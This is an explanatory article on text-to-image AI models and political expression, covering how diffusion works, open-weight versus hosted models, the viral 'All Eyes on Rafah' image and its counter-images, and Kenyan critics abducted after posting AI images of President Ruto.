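# AI-generated memes, satire and protest art, and the line between expression and harm

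## Image models, memes and satire: background

A text-to-image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Since 2022, people with no training in art have used these models to mock politicians, voice grievances and join protests, often within hours of a news event. Others use the same models, and often the same joking tone, to deceive voters, spread hatred or promote a government's war. Companies, police, legislators and judges have drawn the line between expression and harm in different places.

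### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion. During training, software takes a very large number of captioned pictures, most of them from the web, and gradually adds random noise to each one until only static remains. The model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture, given its caption. Once trained, it can start from pure static and remove noise until it produces a new picture. A system from 2016 could generate a picture of a green school bus 32 pixels wide. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) traces the boom in AI imagery to January 2021, when OpenAI published the weights of CLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures.

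Once training is over, making a picture takes four steps:

1. The user types a prompt, and a text encoder converts the words into numbers.
2. The computer fills a grid with random noise. A number called the seed fixes the pattern, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture.
3. The model estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the prompt, and removes some of it. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
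4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid, which holds the picture in compressed form, into full-size pixels.

The user can also set how strongly the prompt steers the result. In step 3 the model makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and software combines them:

estimate = without + *s* × (with − without)

Setting the guidance scale *s* to 7 moves the picture firmly towards the prompt, while a negative value moves it away. *DIFFUSIONDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a collection of early users' prompts and pictures, includes examples of unusual settings. Someone who asked for Superman with *s* at −1 got a bowl of soup, and someone who asked for a plague doctor with only two steps got a blur.

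Newer models keep this outline and improve the parts. The Decoder reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a full vision-language model (one trained on both pictures and text) to process the prompt, and cuts the number of steps from 40 to 4. Some developers have moved away from pure diffusion. Nvidia's image model of November 2026 produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence, and a decoder then turns the pieces into pixels, according to a Chinese report by 凤凰网, *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

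### What changed for someone who cannot draw

Price was never much of an obstacle to making AI images, but a cent or two now buys a picture that people like much better. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 model, at $20 per thousand images, or two cents each. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Image cost one cent per image, and the top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, cost about 21 cents. Artificial Analysis asks people to choose between pairs of pictures and converts their votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Muse Image was rated 1,112 and DALL-E 2 was rated 542. Under the standard Elo formula, that 570-point gap means voters would prefer Muse Image's picture about 96% of the time. The votes measure which picture people like, not which one would fool them.

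Speed matters more for anyone reacting to the news. The Chinese company MiniMax advertises that its H3-Image model can make a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in under ten seconds. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that a smaller Alibaba model needs less than 30 seconds to make a picture on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. At that rate, a user can try forty versions of a joke in twenty minutes.

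The best evidence here on realism comes from Everypixel, which has a commercial interest because it offers its own image generator. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that thirteen production professionals compared leading models for the company. They ranked GPT Image 2 above real photographs overall, but the model had no statistically clear advantage over photographs in direct comparisons. Even matching photographs would be a large improvement over earlier models.

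Image models could produce good faces and lighting before they could produce readable lettering, which memes depend on for captions, placards and mock posters. One way to improve lettering is to reward legibility in training. The Chinese lab Z.ai did this for its GLM-Image model by having a text-recognition program score the lettering in the model's pictures. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that, in the lab's own tests, the model beat other downloadable models at rendering English and Chinese text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that text rendering improved by 91 Elo points between two successive versions of the company's model, enough for the newer version to beat the older one in about 63 of 100 comparisons.

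Image models could depict famous people from the start, because the web is full of captioned photographs of them. A local mayor or head teacher is harder to generate from a name alone. Newer models accept reference pictures, up to 16 in the case of H3-Image, so a user can depict almost anyone by uploading a few snapshots. Hobbyists also share small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that let a model reproduce one character, object or style repeatedly.

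### Open-weight models and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download them and run or alter the model without the maker's supervision. A hosted service runs a model on a company's own computers, where the company can refuse requests.

A company can enforce its rules only on users of its hosted service, because their prompts go to the company's machines. The company can reject a prompt that names a politician, inspect the finished picture before sending it, keep a record and close the account. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the prompt stays on that person's computer. The maker may have included a filter, or code that adds a provenance mark (machine-readable data or a hidden watermark recording that a file came from AI), but the user can delete both. A maker can also keep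 certain kinds of picture out of the training data. That limit remains in the downloaded model, though a determined user can undo it by training the model further.

Stable Diffusion, the model that generated the pictures Wang and colleagues collected, has been available both as a hosted service and as files to download. Before its public release, early users reached it through a bot on the chat platform Discord. The server had rules against illegal, hateful, sexual and violent images, a filter that blurred sexual content, and human moderators, but some forbidden pictures still got through. People who later downloaded the model could use it without moderators. MiniMax now offers H3-Image both as files to download and as a paid service.

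Three things complicate the distinction. First, the licence still applies to a downloaded file. Nvidia permits only non-commercial research and evaluation with its November model, 凤凰网 notes, whereas the MIT licence that some other makers use allows commercial use and alteration. A licence can support a lawsuit only after someone has made a picture. Second, few people will run Nvidia's model at home, because its reference set-up uses four data-centre processors to make one picture about a thousand pixels square. Third, anyone may set up a hosted service around someone else's open-weight model, and its users are then subject to the new host's rules instead of the original maker's.

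The leading open-weight image model has changed repeatedly during 2026. In the spring, a University of Virginia course guide still ranked Black Forest Labs' FLUX models first. By late September, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 first among open-weight models and 18th overall. On 12 November, MiniMax's H3-Image ranked first among open-weight models for both generating and editing images, according to *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Two weeks later, the Chinese company Ant Group released Ming-Image-0.2-Design. TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026) describes it as a six-billion-parameter model for commercial and graphic design, under the MIT licence.

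Only one small outlet reports that Ming now leads the open-weight models. Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design*, ranks it first among them and 24th overall, about 169 points behind the best closed model. That gap means voters would choose the closed model's picture roughly 73 times in 100. Faisal adds that Ant Group tested Ming on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home graphics card has. The lower-ranked Qwen-Image-2.1 may matter more to people who want to make political images at home without supervision.

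### Satire, deception and incitement: one example

Satire uses ridicule or exaggeration to criticise people, institutions or conduct. For example, a user angry that the government has cut pensions might ask an image model for a cartoon of the finance minister asleep on a pile of money, which nobody would take literally.

Within a day, other users have posted versions that keep the pose but change everything else, such as a football chairman asleep on season tickets or a cat asleep on homework. The picture is now a meme, an image or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on in a recognisable shared format. Memes aren't always satire, since the cat version criticises nobody, and most satire never becomes a meme.

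Someone else redraws the minister in the style of an official ministry poster, with the crest, the house typeface and the slogan "Resting on your contributions". This is parody, the imitation of a person or work for comic or critical effect. It works only on viewers who recognise the original. Viewers could also mistake a very good imitation for a real ministry poster, a risk the cartoon did not carry.

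If a user replaces the word "cartoon" in the prompt with "phone photo, office at night, harsh flash", the banknotes and the sofa look real. If the minister is a real person, the picture is now a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that could pass for a true record of a real person, place or event. The definition depends on how the picture looks, so a picture made as a joke can still be a deepfake.

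A political opponent who knows the photograph is a deepfake posts it unaltered with the caption "Leaked tonight: the minister and the bribe money". This is disinformation, which is false content spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. A pensioner who believes the post and forwards it to the family is spreading misinformation, which is false content shared without intent to deceive.

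Incitement is expression that urges others to violence, discrimination or crime and is likely to bring it about. It requires neither the photograph nor a false statement. The original cartoon would become incitement if a user added the minister's home address and wrote "burn it down tonight" to a crowd already gathering in the next street. The same words from an account with no followers would urge a crime without making one likely. This is only a working definition, and legal tests for incitement vary from country to country.

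Many of the differences between these cases lie outside the picture, in the caption, the audience and what the poster knows. Software that checks prompts or pixels might catch the photographic version of the minister, but it cannot detect whether the poster is joking or lying. A label telling viewers that AI made or altered the content would help with the fake photograph but not with the address. Too much enforcement also does harm. If the police arrest the author of the cartoon, other people may stop talking about pensions for fear of punishment, even though such talk is lawful. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

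Satirical images like the one of the sleeping minister have a long history. In 1831 the French artist Honoré Daumier drew King Louis-Philippe as the giant Gargantua, swallowing baskets of the people's coins, and a court sent Daumier to prison for six months. Forty years later in New York, Thomas Nast drew the corrupt city boss William Tweed with a money bag for a head. In 1932 John Heartfield made a photomontage of Adolf Hitler with a gullet full of gold coins. Persecutors have used cartoons too. The Nazi weekly *Der Stürmer* printed antisemitic caricatures for two decades, and in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted its publisher, Julius Streicher, of crimes against humanity for inciting murder and extermination. All these artists needed years of practice and somebody willing to print their work, which gave editors and censors a chance to stop it. People can now make images with text-to-image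 models without that practice, and share them on social media without a printer. Oppenlaender compares the change to the arrival of photography, and observes that an image no longer necessarily reflects the effort behind it.

### What early users asked for

The largest early record of the prompts people typed comes from that Discord server. Wang and colleagues downloaded the chat messages, matched each image to its prompt and settings, and published 14 million images with 1.8 million distinct prompts. They then used software to find names in the prompts. More than 65,000 images came from prompts that included "Donald Trump", and more than 48,000 from prompts that included "Joe Biden". Some prompts were unflattering, asking for a politician "as Gollum with hair" or "arrested in handcuffs".

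Although these counts are large, Trump's name accounts for just under half of one per cent of the images, and Biden's for about a third of one per cent. The counts are also of images rather than people. The dataset holds nearly eight images per distinct prompt on average, so at that rate 65,000 images would come from fewer than 9,000 prompts, and a few enthusiasts could have written many of those. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the prompts about politicians were hostile.

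Prompt logs are good evidence of what people wanted to see. Each entry has a time and a scrambled username, so researchers can follow one person's successive attempts and check whether requests for a politician jump after a news event. Wording such as "oil painting" or "press photo" shows what style the person wanted. When Wang and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, those about celebrities fell near the photography requests and far from the art. Many people who asked for a famous face apparently wanted something like a photograph, and deepfakes start with that kind of request.

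The motive behind a prompt is harder to determine. "Arrested in handcuffs" could come from a satirist, a supporter who fears an arrest, an opponent who wants one, a hobbyist testing whether the model can draw handcuffs, or someone preparing a hoax. The log does not record whether the person posted the picture, with what caption, or who saw it. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt for "scientists putting microchips into a vaccine" as generating misinformation. Such a picture could support a conspiracy theory, but it could also illustrate an article mocking the theory. Software is unreliable even at the easier task of detecting toxic and sexual prompts. When the researchers checked an automatic detector against their own reading, only about 36 per cent of the prompts it flagged had been flagged correctly.

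The sample is also skewed. Wang and colleagues suspect that these early users were mostly AI art enthusiasts who had used other models, and 98.3 per cent of the prompts were in English. The server's rules will have deterred some people from asking for the worst things, or sent them elsewhere. The sample is therefore weak evidence of what a wider public would ask for, or what people type when nobody is moderating.

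*Non-malicious image sharing on social media platforms*, a draft from the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, examines why members of three Facebook groups shared AI images in April 2024. It responds partly to research by Renee DiResta and Josh Goldstein on spammers and scammers who post such images. The largest group, "Cursed AI", had about 837,000 members who shared eerie or absurd pictures. The author spent more than 100 hours there over a year, sorted posts from one short period in each group by subject, ran a poll, and collected comments and interviews.

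Members of the "Cursed AI" group posted 74 times in one hour. Twenty posts referred to films, games or books, nine resembled horror, and two were political. The lists for the other two groups, which cover 33 posts in total, have no political category. In a poll, 33 people chose their reasons for sharing from a list. Enjoyment of the content drew 39 per cent of the answers, the weirdness of the models 30 per cent, and money 4 per cent. A contributor to another of the groups gave several motives, including wanting "to light-heartedly mess with people". The author concludes that typical members were playing and exploring, with no malicious purpose.

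That is plausible for hobby groups, but the evidence offers little support for it beyond them. The author states that the polls and comments are not representative and that the text "does not claim to be presenting empirical research". The poll was up for about 20 minutes before it was removed for breaking the group's rules. A moderator in the community around Midjourney, a popular hosted service, pointed out to the author that people are unlikely to admit in a poll that they share pictures in order to lie. Two political posts are also too few to show anything about the people who make political images.

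The draft is more useful on what happens to a picture after its maker posts it. Pictures of Jesus as a shrimp developed partly in "AI Art Universe", another of the three groups, where members made them for fun. Spam pages later filled Facebook with similar images to attract attention. In late 2023 a fan's AI-made poster for a nonexistent prequel to the film *The Polar Express* became one of the 20 most widely viewed items on Facebook. The original post was labelled "For entertainment purposes only! Not real!", but commenters still had to tell one another that it was fake.

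## "All Eyes on Rafah": a protest image shared about 50 million times

In May 2024, another picture that probably began in a Facebook group for AI hobbyists spread much further. It shows a huge camp of tents in a desert, some of them spelling out "All Eyes on Rafah", and Instagram users shared it nearly 50 million times within a week. Rafah is a city at the southern end of the Gaza Strip. More than a million Palestinians had taken shelter there from Israel's war against Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza. The Daily Dot quotes a journalist at BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, who said it was the most viral AI-generated image they had seen.

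### Two makers and a missing watermark

The slogan predates the image. In February 2024, when Israel was threatening to invade Rafah, Richard Peeperkorn, the World Health Organization's representative in the Palestinian territories, told journalists that "all eyes" were on the city. Activists took up the phrase at rallies and online, according to BBC's *All Eyes on Rafah*.

Zila AbKa, a 39-year-old science teacher on the island of Borneo, wanted to make political art about the people sheltering in Rafah. The US radio network NPR interviewed her for Michigan Public's *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image*. She asked Microsoft's hosted Image Creator for dense rows of tents, with white ones spelling out the slogan. She added two watermarks, one marking the image as AI-generated and one naming her as its creator. On 14 February she posted it to Prompters Malaya, a Facebook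 group for sharing AI images with about 250,000 members, mostly Malaysians, and then more or less forgot about it. *Malaysian woman behind viral 'All Eyes on Rafah' AI image* (Selvam, 2024) quotes her caption, which asked what "smallest jihad" (religious struggle) remained for people who could not take up swords.

Israel's ground offensive in Rafah began in early May. On 26 May, an Israeli air strike and the fire that followed killed at least 45 people in a camp for displaced Palestinians, according to Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry. Israel said it had targeted two Hamas commanders and that a secondary explosion might have caused the fire. The picture began spreading on social media the next day, according to DW. The version that spread came from Amirul Shah, a 21-year-old college student in Kuala Lumpur, who had posted it on Instagram as a template for others to reuse. It was taller than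 AbKa's picture and had snow-capped mountains in the background. It carried the tag of Shah's photography account but no notice that it was AI-generated.

404 Media's *Viral ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Came From Facebook Group* drew attention to the February version and its missing watermark. AbKa believes Shah cropped her picture just above the watermarks and used an AI tool to extend the background. When she tried this on her own file, she got an image strikingly similar to the viral one. Shah told NPR he had never seen her picture. He thought he had used Image Creator too, but could not remember.

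The evidence for AbKa's account is circumstantial but strong. The letters and the tents beside them are identical in the two pictures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because each picture starts from random noise. NPR tried dozens of times to recreate the image with Image Creator and never came close, and most of the attempts misspelled the slogan. Shah blocked a reporter who pressed him about this. AbKa was offended at first, then decided that if the aim was to spread awareness, she ought to thank Shah. American law would have given her little support, since the US Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to protect AI-generated images.

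### Neither satire nor a believable photograph

Oscar and Fahd, who teach visual communication at the University of Technology Sydney, observe that the picture looks like a drone photograph but has no people in it. The light is golden, the tents stand in even rows, and there are no flags. The picture ridicules nobody, so it is not satire, and its only message is a request for attention.

The image is also hard to classify as a deepfake. Someone scrolling quickly might mistake the rows of tents for an aerial photograph of a camp for displaced families, but the tents spell out an English slogan at the foot of a snowy mountain range, which makes the scene implausible as a photograph. The image works more like a poster. It became a meme in the fuller sense once opponents began responding with their own pictures and slogans.

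### Why it spread

Shah posted the picture in his Instagram Story, which by default disappears after a day, with the "Add Yours" feature switched on. The feature, introduced in 2021, lets viewers put the same picture in their own Stories in a couple of clicks, with a caption if they like. Their followers can then do the same. Instagram displays a running count of the people who have shared the picture this way, which had reached 47 million by Thursday 30 May. The count doesn't measure how many people saw the picture or what they thought of it.

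Stories also suited a political image because they go mainly to people who already follow the account. The Daily Beast reported that Instagram had stopped recommending political content to users by default in February 2024, but that change would have done little to slow this image's spread.

The easy template does not fully explain the image's spread, because other pictures used it and spread far less. Anastasia Kavada, who teaches media and campaigning at the University of Westminster, told the BBC that timing and political context mattered most, since the strike had outraged many people. The picture's history fits this. AbKa's version was in a large Facebook group for three months without spreading widely, and a near-copy went viral the day after 45 people died. But the near-copy was also on a different platform and in a more shareable format, so the comparison cannot separate the effect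 of the strike from that of the template.

Celebrities with very large followings helped spread the image, including Dua Lipa, Lewis Hamilton and the models Gigi and Bella Hadid. *Prominent peaks and social discourses of the 2023 Escalation*, a study of social media posts about the war, found that the posts with the highest engagement were overwhelmingly about whether celebrities had spoken up and what they had said. Users criticised those who stayed silent. The study's examples predate the Rafah image, but they suggest that by May 2024 many famous people had a reason to want something brief and safe to post.

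Less evidence supports the idea that people shared the picture because AI had made it. An article in The Conversation argued that AI images are especially good at catching the eye of someone scrolling, but it did not test this. Felix Simon, who researches AI and public debate at the University of Oxford, told NPR that AI mattered far less than the slogan, the timing and the celebrities. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird protest movement, also points away from AI as the cause. It used a statistical model to examine which of 93 visual elements were associated with wide sharing. Real photographs that referred to Taiwan significantly raised a post's virality. AI pictures, such as a whale curled around the island, served as symbols that people could easily pass on. The Rafah image served the same purpose, although a photograph of a protest is much easier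 to share than one of a burned body.

### Did a bloodless picture slip past the moderators?

Many commentators thought the picture succeeded because it contained nothing Instagram would remove. The newsletter writer Ryan Broderick, quoted by the Jewish news agency JTA, called it "vague and abstract enough" to get past both censors and filters. Shah similarly told NPR that Instagram had removed graphic war images he posted, and that AI pictures spread faster.

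Meta, which owns Instagram, had a policy of removing particularly violent images, such as videos of charred bodies, but allowing some graphic content that people posted to condemn abuses, according to Institute of Network Cultures' *ALL EYES ON RAFAH NOT AI*. In practice, Meta removed more than the policy required. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the company set its software to remove posts from Israel and Gaza on weaker evidence of a violation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, found that this made mistaken removals more likely. Human Rights Watch documented more than 1,050 takedowns and other restrictions on posts by Palestinians and their supporters in October and November 2023, according to Los Angeles Times' *‘All Eyes on Rafah.’ A viral post uses AI*.

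In the best test, The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), journalists created a new hashtag, posted war photographs and ordinary pictures under it from test accounts, and checked which ones appeared on the hashtag's page. The war photographs showed tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings, but no casualties. Fewer than a third of them appeared, compared with 92 per cent of the other posts in the same round. Overall, war photographs were 8.5 times as likely to be hidden as other posts. Meta declined to explain the result, but denied that it deliberately suppressed any particular voice.

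This is good evidence that Instagram made photographs of the war harder to find. It is weaker evidence about the Rafah image, because the test used about 20 war photographs and looked at hashtag pages, while the Rafah image spread through Stories. Moderation was also inconsistent. The Intercept (2023) reported that after the explosion at Gaza's al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, Instagram took down some pictures of the scene while other users were able to post graphic ones.

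Within days of the AI image, users including the climate activist Greta Thunberg were sharing a real photograph of a crowd around bodies in white shrouds, with the same slogan and "Add Yours" button. PetaPixel's *New ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Goes Viral* (2024) put its shares at close to two million, about 4% of the AI image's total. Instagram did, then, let a photograph of the dead circulate widely. Content filters may explain part of the gap, but the photograph also arrived later, and many people may not have wanted to post a picture of corpses in their Stories even if no filter would have stopped them.

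### The objections and the replies

The most common complaint was that the picture made the war look cleaner than it was. "Gaza is not a sanitized AI-generated landscape with snow-capped mountains," wrote Daniel Etter, a Pulitzer Prize-winning photographer. Photographs taken after the strike showed debris, smouldering tents and grey smoke. AbKa and Shah both rejected the criticism when NPR asked them about it, and said that AI images can get people to engage with the war. Shah had already apologised on Instagram to anyone who disliked the picture, but asked them not to "look down on the Rafah issue now".

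Two journalists working in Gaza also defended the image. In *AI Overtakes Real Images of War* (Ghosh, 2024), Hatem Hany says that the world had grown tired of images of blood, and Ahmed al-Danaf says that repetition had taken away some of their force. Two people cannot represent a profession, but their view carries some weight because critics often claimed to speak for reporters like them. Psychological research partly supports them. *It matters what you see* argues that graphic pictures of war may amplify distress and that declining to share them is socially responsible. That supports leaving out the bodies, but it doesn't justify inventing a tidy camp, since a drawing or a plain line of text would have spared viewers just as well.

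Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch made a different objection. She found it disturbing that platforms censored people who posted real evidence while a synthetic picture went viral. Her complaint is mostly about Instagram, and the moderation evidence supports it. It is harder to say whether the AI image itself displaced photographs. For The Forward's *Viral meme urges ‘all eyes on Rafah’*, the writer asked Instagram followers about the image, and most of the dozen or so who answered had seen it from friends who normally posted nothing about the war. Those friends probably would not have posted a photograph instead. But 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah’s Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* found that the image's success set off a boom in AI pictures of the attack on Facebook and Instagram, which competed with real photographs for attention.

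Others objected that sharing the picture took no effort. Josh Kaplan of The Jewish Chronicle called the post a vapid and lazy way to say "I care". Pro-Palestinian campaigners compared it with the black squares that Instagram users posted in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd, though Dazed considers the comparison imperfect because institutions had been much readier to endorse Black Lives Matter. Several of The Forward's respondents preferred to share articles, statistics or fundraising pages. Sarah Jackson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in TIME, however, that posting is worthwhile if the point is to show that one belongs to a group that cares. Some people who shared the image also did more, such as the actor Nicola Coughlan, who was raising money for aid to Gaza at the time (Salon, 2024).

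### The counter-images

Supporters of Israel objected that the picture left out the Hamas attack of 7 October, in which about 1,200 people died and 252 were taken hostage. Some responded with their own AI images. The best known shows a gunman in front of a red-haired baby, with the words "Where were your eyes on October 7?" The baby represents Kfir Bibas, a one-year-old hostage. According to Ynet, a group called Diploact launched the campaign and Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, shared it. Israel's official X account also posted the image. Another picture showed a child in a tunnel, with an appeal to people whose eyes were on Rafah to help find the hostages.

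These images had a much smaller audience. The first was reportedly shared 400,000 to 500,000 times, about a hundredth of the original's total, and The Forward counted about 53,000 shares for the second. Instagram also removed the October 7 image from some accounts and blocked its creator. Meta then said the image broke no rules and blamed a technical issue, so moderation errors affected both sides.

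Alana Zeitchik, a New York writer, had six relatives taken hostage on 7 October, one of whom was still in captivity. She called sharing any of the new AI images, for either side, "careless and thoughtless". She wrote that neither the hostages nor the people of Gaza were a social media trend, and asked people to share the words and demands of those directly affected.

### Was anyone deceived?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who shared the picture, so the number who took it for a photograph is unknown. Some viewers knew very little about the subject. New Statesman (2024) mentions users who asked "who is Rafah?" The Daily Dot could not confirm at first that AI had made the image, and Instagram had not labelled it when the Los Angeles Times wrote about it. AbKa's notice would have confirmed that AI made it, but the notice was lettering near the edge of the picture, and cropping was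 enough to remove it.

Even viewers who didn't realise the image was AI-generated would not have been misled about the main facts, since there had been a strike, people had died, and hundreds of thousands were living in tents. They were most likely to be wrong about conditions in the camp, because the neat rows made it look organised. If AbKa is right, Shah's tag also misled people about who had made the picture.

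Two other pictures from the same week were more misleading. The photograph in the "real image" template was genuine, but Ahmad Salem had taken it outside a different hospital in Gaza on 25 December 2023, five months before the strike that people claimed it showed. Sellers (2024), in *Image Purporting To Show Fire In Rafah Near Tent Camp Is AI-Generated*, examined a picture that an Instagram video presented as the fire itself. Detection software rated it 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and a forensics expert also judged it inauthentic. Unlike the tent poster, both pictures came with a specific claim about an event, and in both cases the claim was false.

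Some critics feared a less direct harm, that AI images would lead people to doubt real ones. One user quoted by Salon argued that AI pictures were a bad idea when opponents were already dismissing real Palestinian footage as fake. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) examines how accusations of fakery are used as a political weapon against the victims of a war, as well as the AI images that Israelis and their supporters made. The worry is reasonable, but no one has measured whether the Rafah image made anyone doubt a real photograph.

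### What did 50 million shares achieve?

Academic work on the image's effects is thin. *Viral Humanitarian Imagery* (Luhuringbudi, Liza and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the image raised awareness and spurred "tangible action". Its evidence is posts by celebrities and pages from news organisations, with counts of likes and comments. The researchers chose public figures who were already active on the issue and had at least a million followers on average, which made strong engagement almost certain. The paper also dates the campaign from January to April 2024, although the image went viral in late May, and acknowledges that it did not study what happened offline. A companion article with some of the same authors, *Humanitarian Crisis and Digital Advocacy* (Luhuringbudi, Putra and colleagues, 2025), credits the campaign with influencing global perceptions, but it relies on viral images and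 news reports and does not measure opinion before and after the campaign.

Political reactions are also weak evidence of the picture's influence. President Emmanuel Macron of France condemned the strikes and called for a ceasefire on Monday 27 May, the day the picture began to spread. But he was responding to the deaths, as were many of the people sharing the picture.

The Week's *Does 'slacktivism' work?* reports that studies of online activism have not established whether it makes people more likely to donate or attend a protest. There is also little evidence that posting replaces offline action. The critics who called the image useless and the scholars who credited it with mobilising people therefore both claimed more than anyone has shown.

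Sharing an image can also have effects the sharers did not intend. In September 2015 a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned in the Mediterranean, reached 20 million screens in under 12 hours. *Rites de Passage* (2022) summarises research by Rebecca Adler-Nissen and colleagues, which found that after the wave of emotion, the debate moved from letting refugees in towards stopping them from arriving. In Rafah, attention faded and the destruction continued. In *All eyes on Rafah* (The Mercury, 2026), a student columnist wrote that the city had since been destroyed and that many displaced families did not know whether they would ever return.

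## Images mocking presidents in Kenya and Indonesia, and what happened to their makers

The makers of the Rafah picture faced criticism and a dispute over credit. Seven months later in Kenya, armed men abducted two young people who had posted AI images of President William Ruto in a coffin. In May 2025, Indonesian police arrested an art student over an AI image of two presidents kissing, under a law that allowed a 12-year prison sentence. Neither the two Kenyans nor the student are known to have stood trial, so no judge is known to have decided whether the pictures were lawful.

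### From tax protests to coffin pictures

On 25 June 2024, Kenya's National Assembly passed a bill that raised taxes, and a huge crowd of young protesters broke into the parliament grounds. They fought the police, stole the ceremonial mace and took selfies (Ndungu, *The evolving tactics of Gen Z opposition*, 2025). President Ruto dropped the bill, but by then the protesters were also angry about corruption and police violence. Rights groups accuse the security forces of killing at least 60 people (AFP, *Kenya student on trial for fake caption of Ruto 'funeral'*, 2025). Later marches drew smaller crowds, and much of the dissent moved online.

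Kenyans had often mocked Ruto before. The journalist Odanga Madung lists some of his nicknames in a Guardian article, reposted on a Kenyan forum as *Int'l Media vs Kasongo* (Eng'iti, 2025). Kenyans called him Zakayo, after the tax collector in the Bible, when he raised taxes. They called him Kasongo for his frequent trips abroad, after a song in which a woman urges her husband to come home. Each nickname brought a new wave of memes and AI images.

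By late 2024 some of the images showed Ruto dead. The social network X had built an AI system, Grok, into its app, so users could make and post pictures there. Mark Kaigwa, who runs a digital marketing company in Nairobi, told Wasike (*Why Kenya is cracking down on viral AI-generated content*, 2025) that people had used Grok to put political leaders in coffins. Midjourney blocked images of China's president, Xi Jinping, to avoid controversy, but Grok evidently allowed images of leaders in coffins.

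In *Digital Ruptures* (2025), Job Mwaura of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich studied this wave of satire using public posts and discussions, policy documents, and reports by rights groups and journalists. Mwaura calls the coffin pictures the most iconic example. Others included invented speeches by ministers and caricatures of officials as puppets, some of which were shared tens of thousands of times within hours. Activists also used AI to translate and simplify policy documents. Mwaura's main argument is that AI and other digital tools strengthened both activists and the state, because the state was expanding its monitoring of social media and phone data at the same time.

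That account is plausible, but Mwaura does not say how many posts he read or how he chose them. The paper therefore offers little support for his conclusion that AI content became "a primary vernacular of political expression" in Kenya.

*AI-Generated Political Imagery and Public Perception in Rural Kenya* (Mburu, 2026) reports that death or coffins appeared in 38 of the 120 AI images of Ruto in its sample, but its numbers are hard to trust. The stated sampling period, January 2022 to March 2024, began before Ruto was president and ended before the protests. Mburu also reports that 65 per cent of comments treated the scenes as real or symbolically true, which combines people who believed the images were real with people who thought, for example, that a coffin summed up the state of Ruto's presidency.

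### The abductions of December 2024

On 21 December 2024, four armed men in masks took Billy Mwangi, a 24-year-old student, from a barber's shop in Embu and drove off with him in a pick-up truck. *Family in Embu demands answers after son's alleged abduction over AI-generated post* (Njoroge, 2024) reports that four armed men had also seized Peter Muteti, 22, at a supermarket in Nairobi. Both Mwangi and Muteti had posted AI-generated pictures of President William Ruto on X.

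The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, an independent public body, gave its count of abductions and enforced disappearances on 26 December. *Statement on the Recent Surge of Abductions/Enforced Disappearances in Kenya* (Mule, 2024) reports 82 cases since June, 13 of them in the previous three months, with 29 people still missing. The commission named the seven people taken in December, and later press reports describe what several of them had published and where they reappeared.

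| Person | Date taken, according to the commission | Known work or link | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Mbisi | 17 December | None reported | Still missing on 26 December |
| Billy Mwangi | 21 December | AI image of Ruto in a coffin | Reappeared in Embu on 6 January |
| Peter Muteti | 21 December | AI images of Ruto in a coffin | Reappeared in Nairobi on 6 January |
| Bernard Kavuli | 22 December | Online criticism of the government | Reappeared in Kitale on 6 January |
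| Naomi, known as @Jabertotoo | 24 December | None reported | Safe by 26 December |
| Gideon Kibet | 25 December | Silhouette cartoons of Ruto | Reappeared in Luanda, western Kenya, on 6 January |
| Rony Kiplang'at | 25 December | Brother of Gideon Kibet | Reappeared in Machakos on 6 January |

Reports conflict on how many of these people had used AI. The Associated Press reported in *Kenya human rights groups raise concerns over abductions of government critics* (ABC News) that four social media users went missing after sharing AI images of Ruto. AFP reported in *Four abducted Kenyans freed* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) only that at least two of the missing had posted AI pictures of Ruto in a coffin. The evidence supports the lower number. Madung says that Mwangi posted such a picture and that Muteti created several.

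Accounts conflict most about Kibet, who drew under the name Kibet Bull. Wasike says that he too shared AI images of Ruto in a coffin. Madung describes black-and-white silhouettes that Kibet created himself, and Citizen Digital's *Cartoonist Kibet Bull freed two weeks after abduction* also identifies him by his silhouettes. He may have reposted a coffin picture, as many Kenyans did, but nobody has produced such a post. Most likely, reporters mixed up the two kinds of satire because the abductions happened in the same week.

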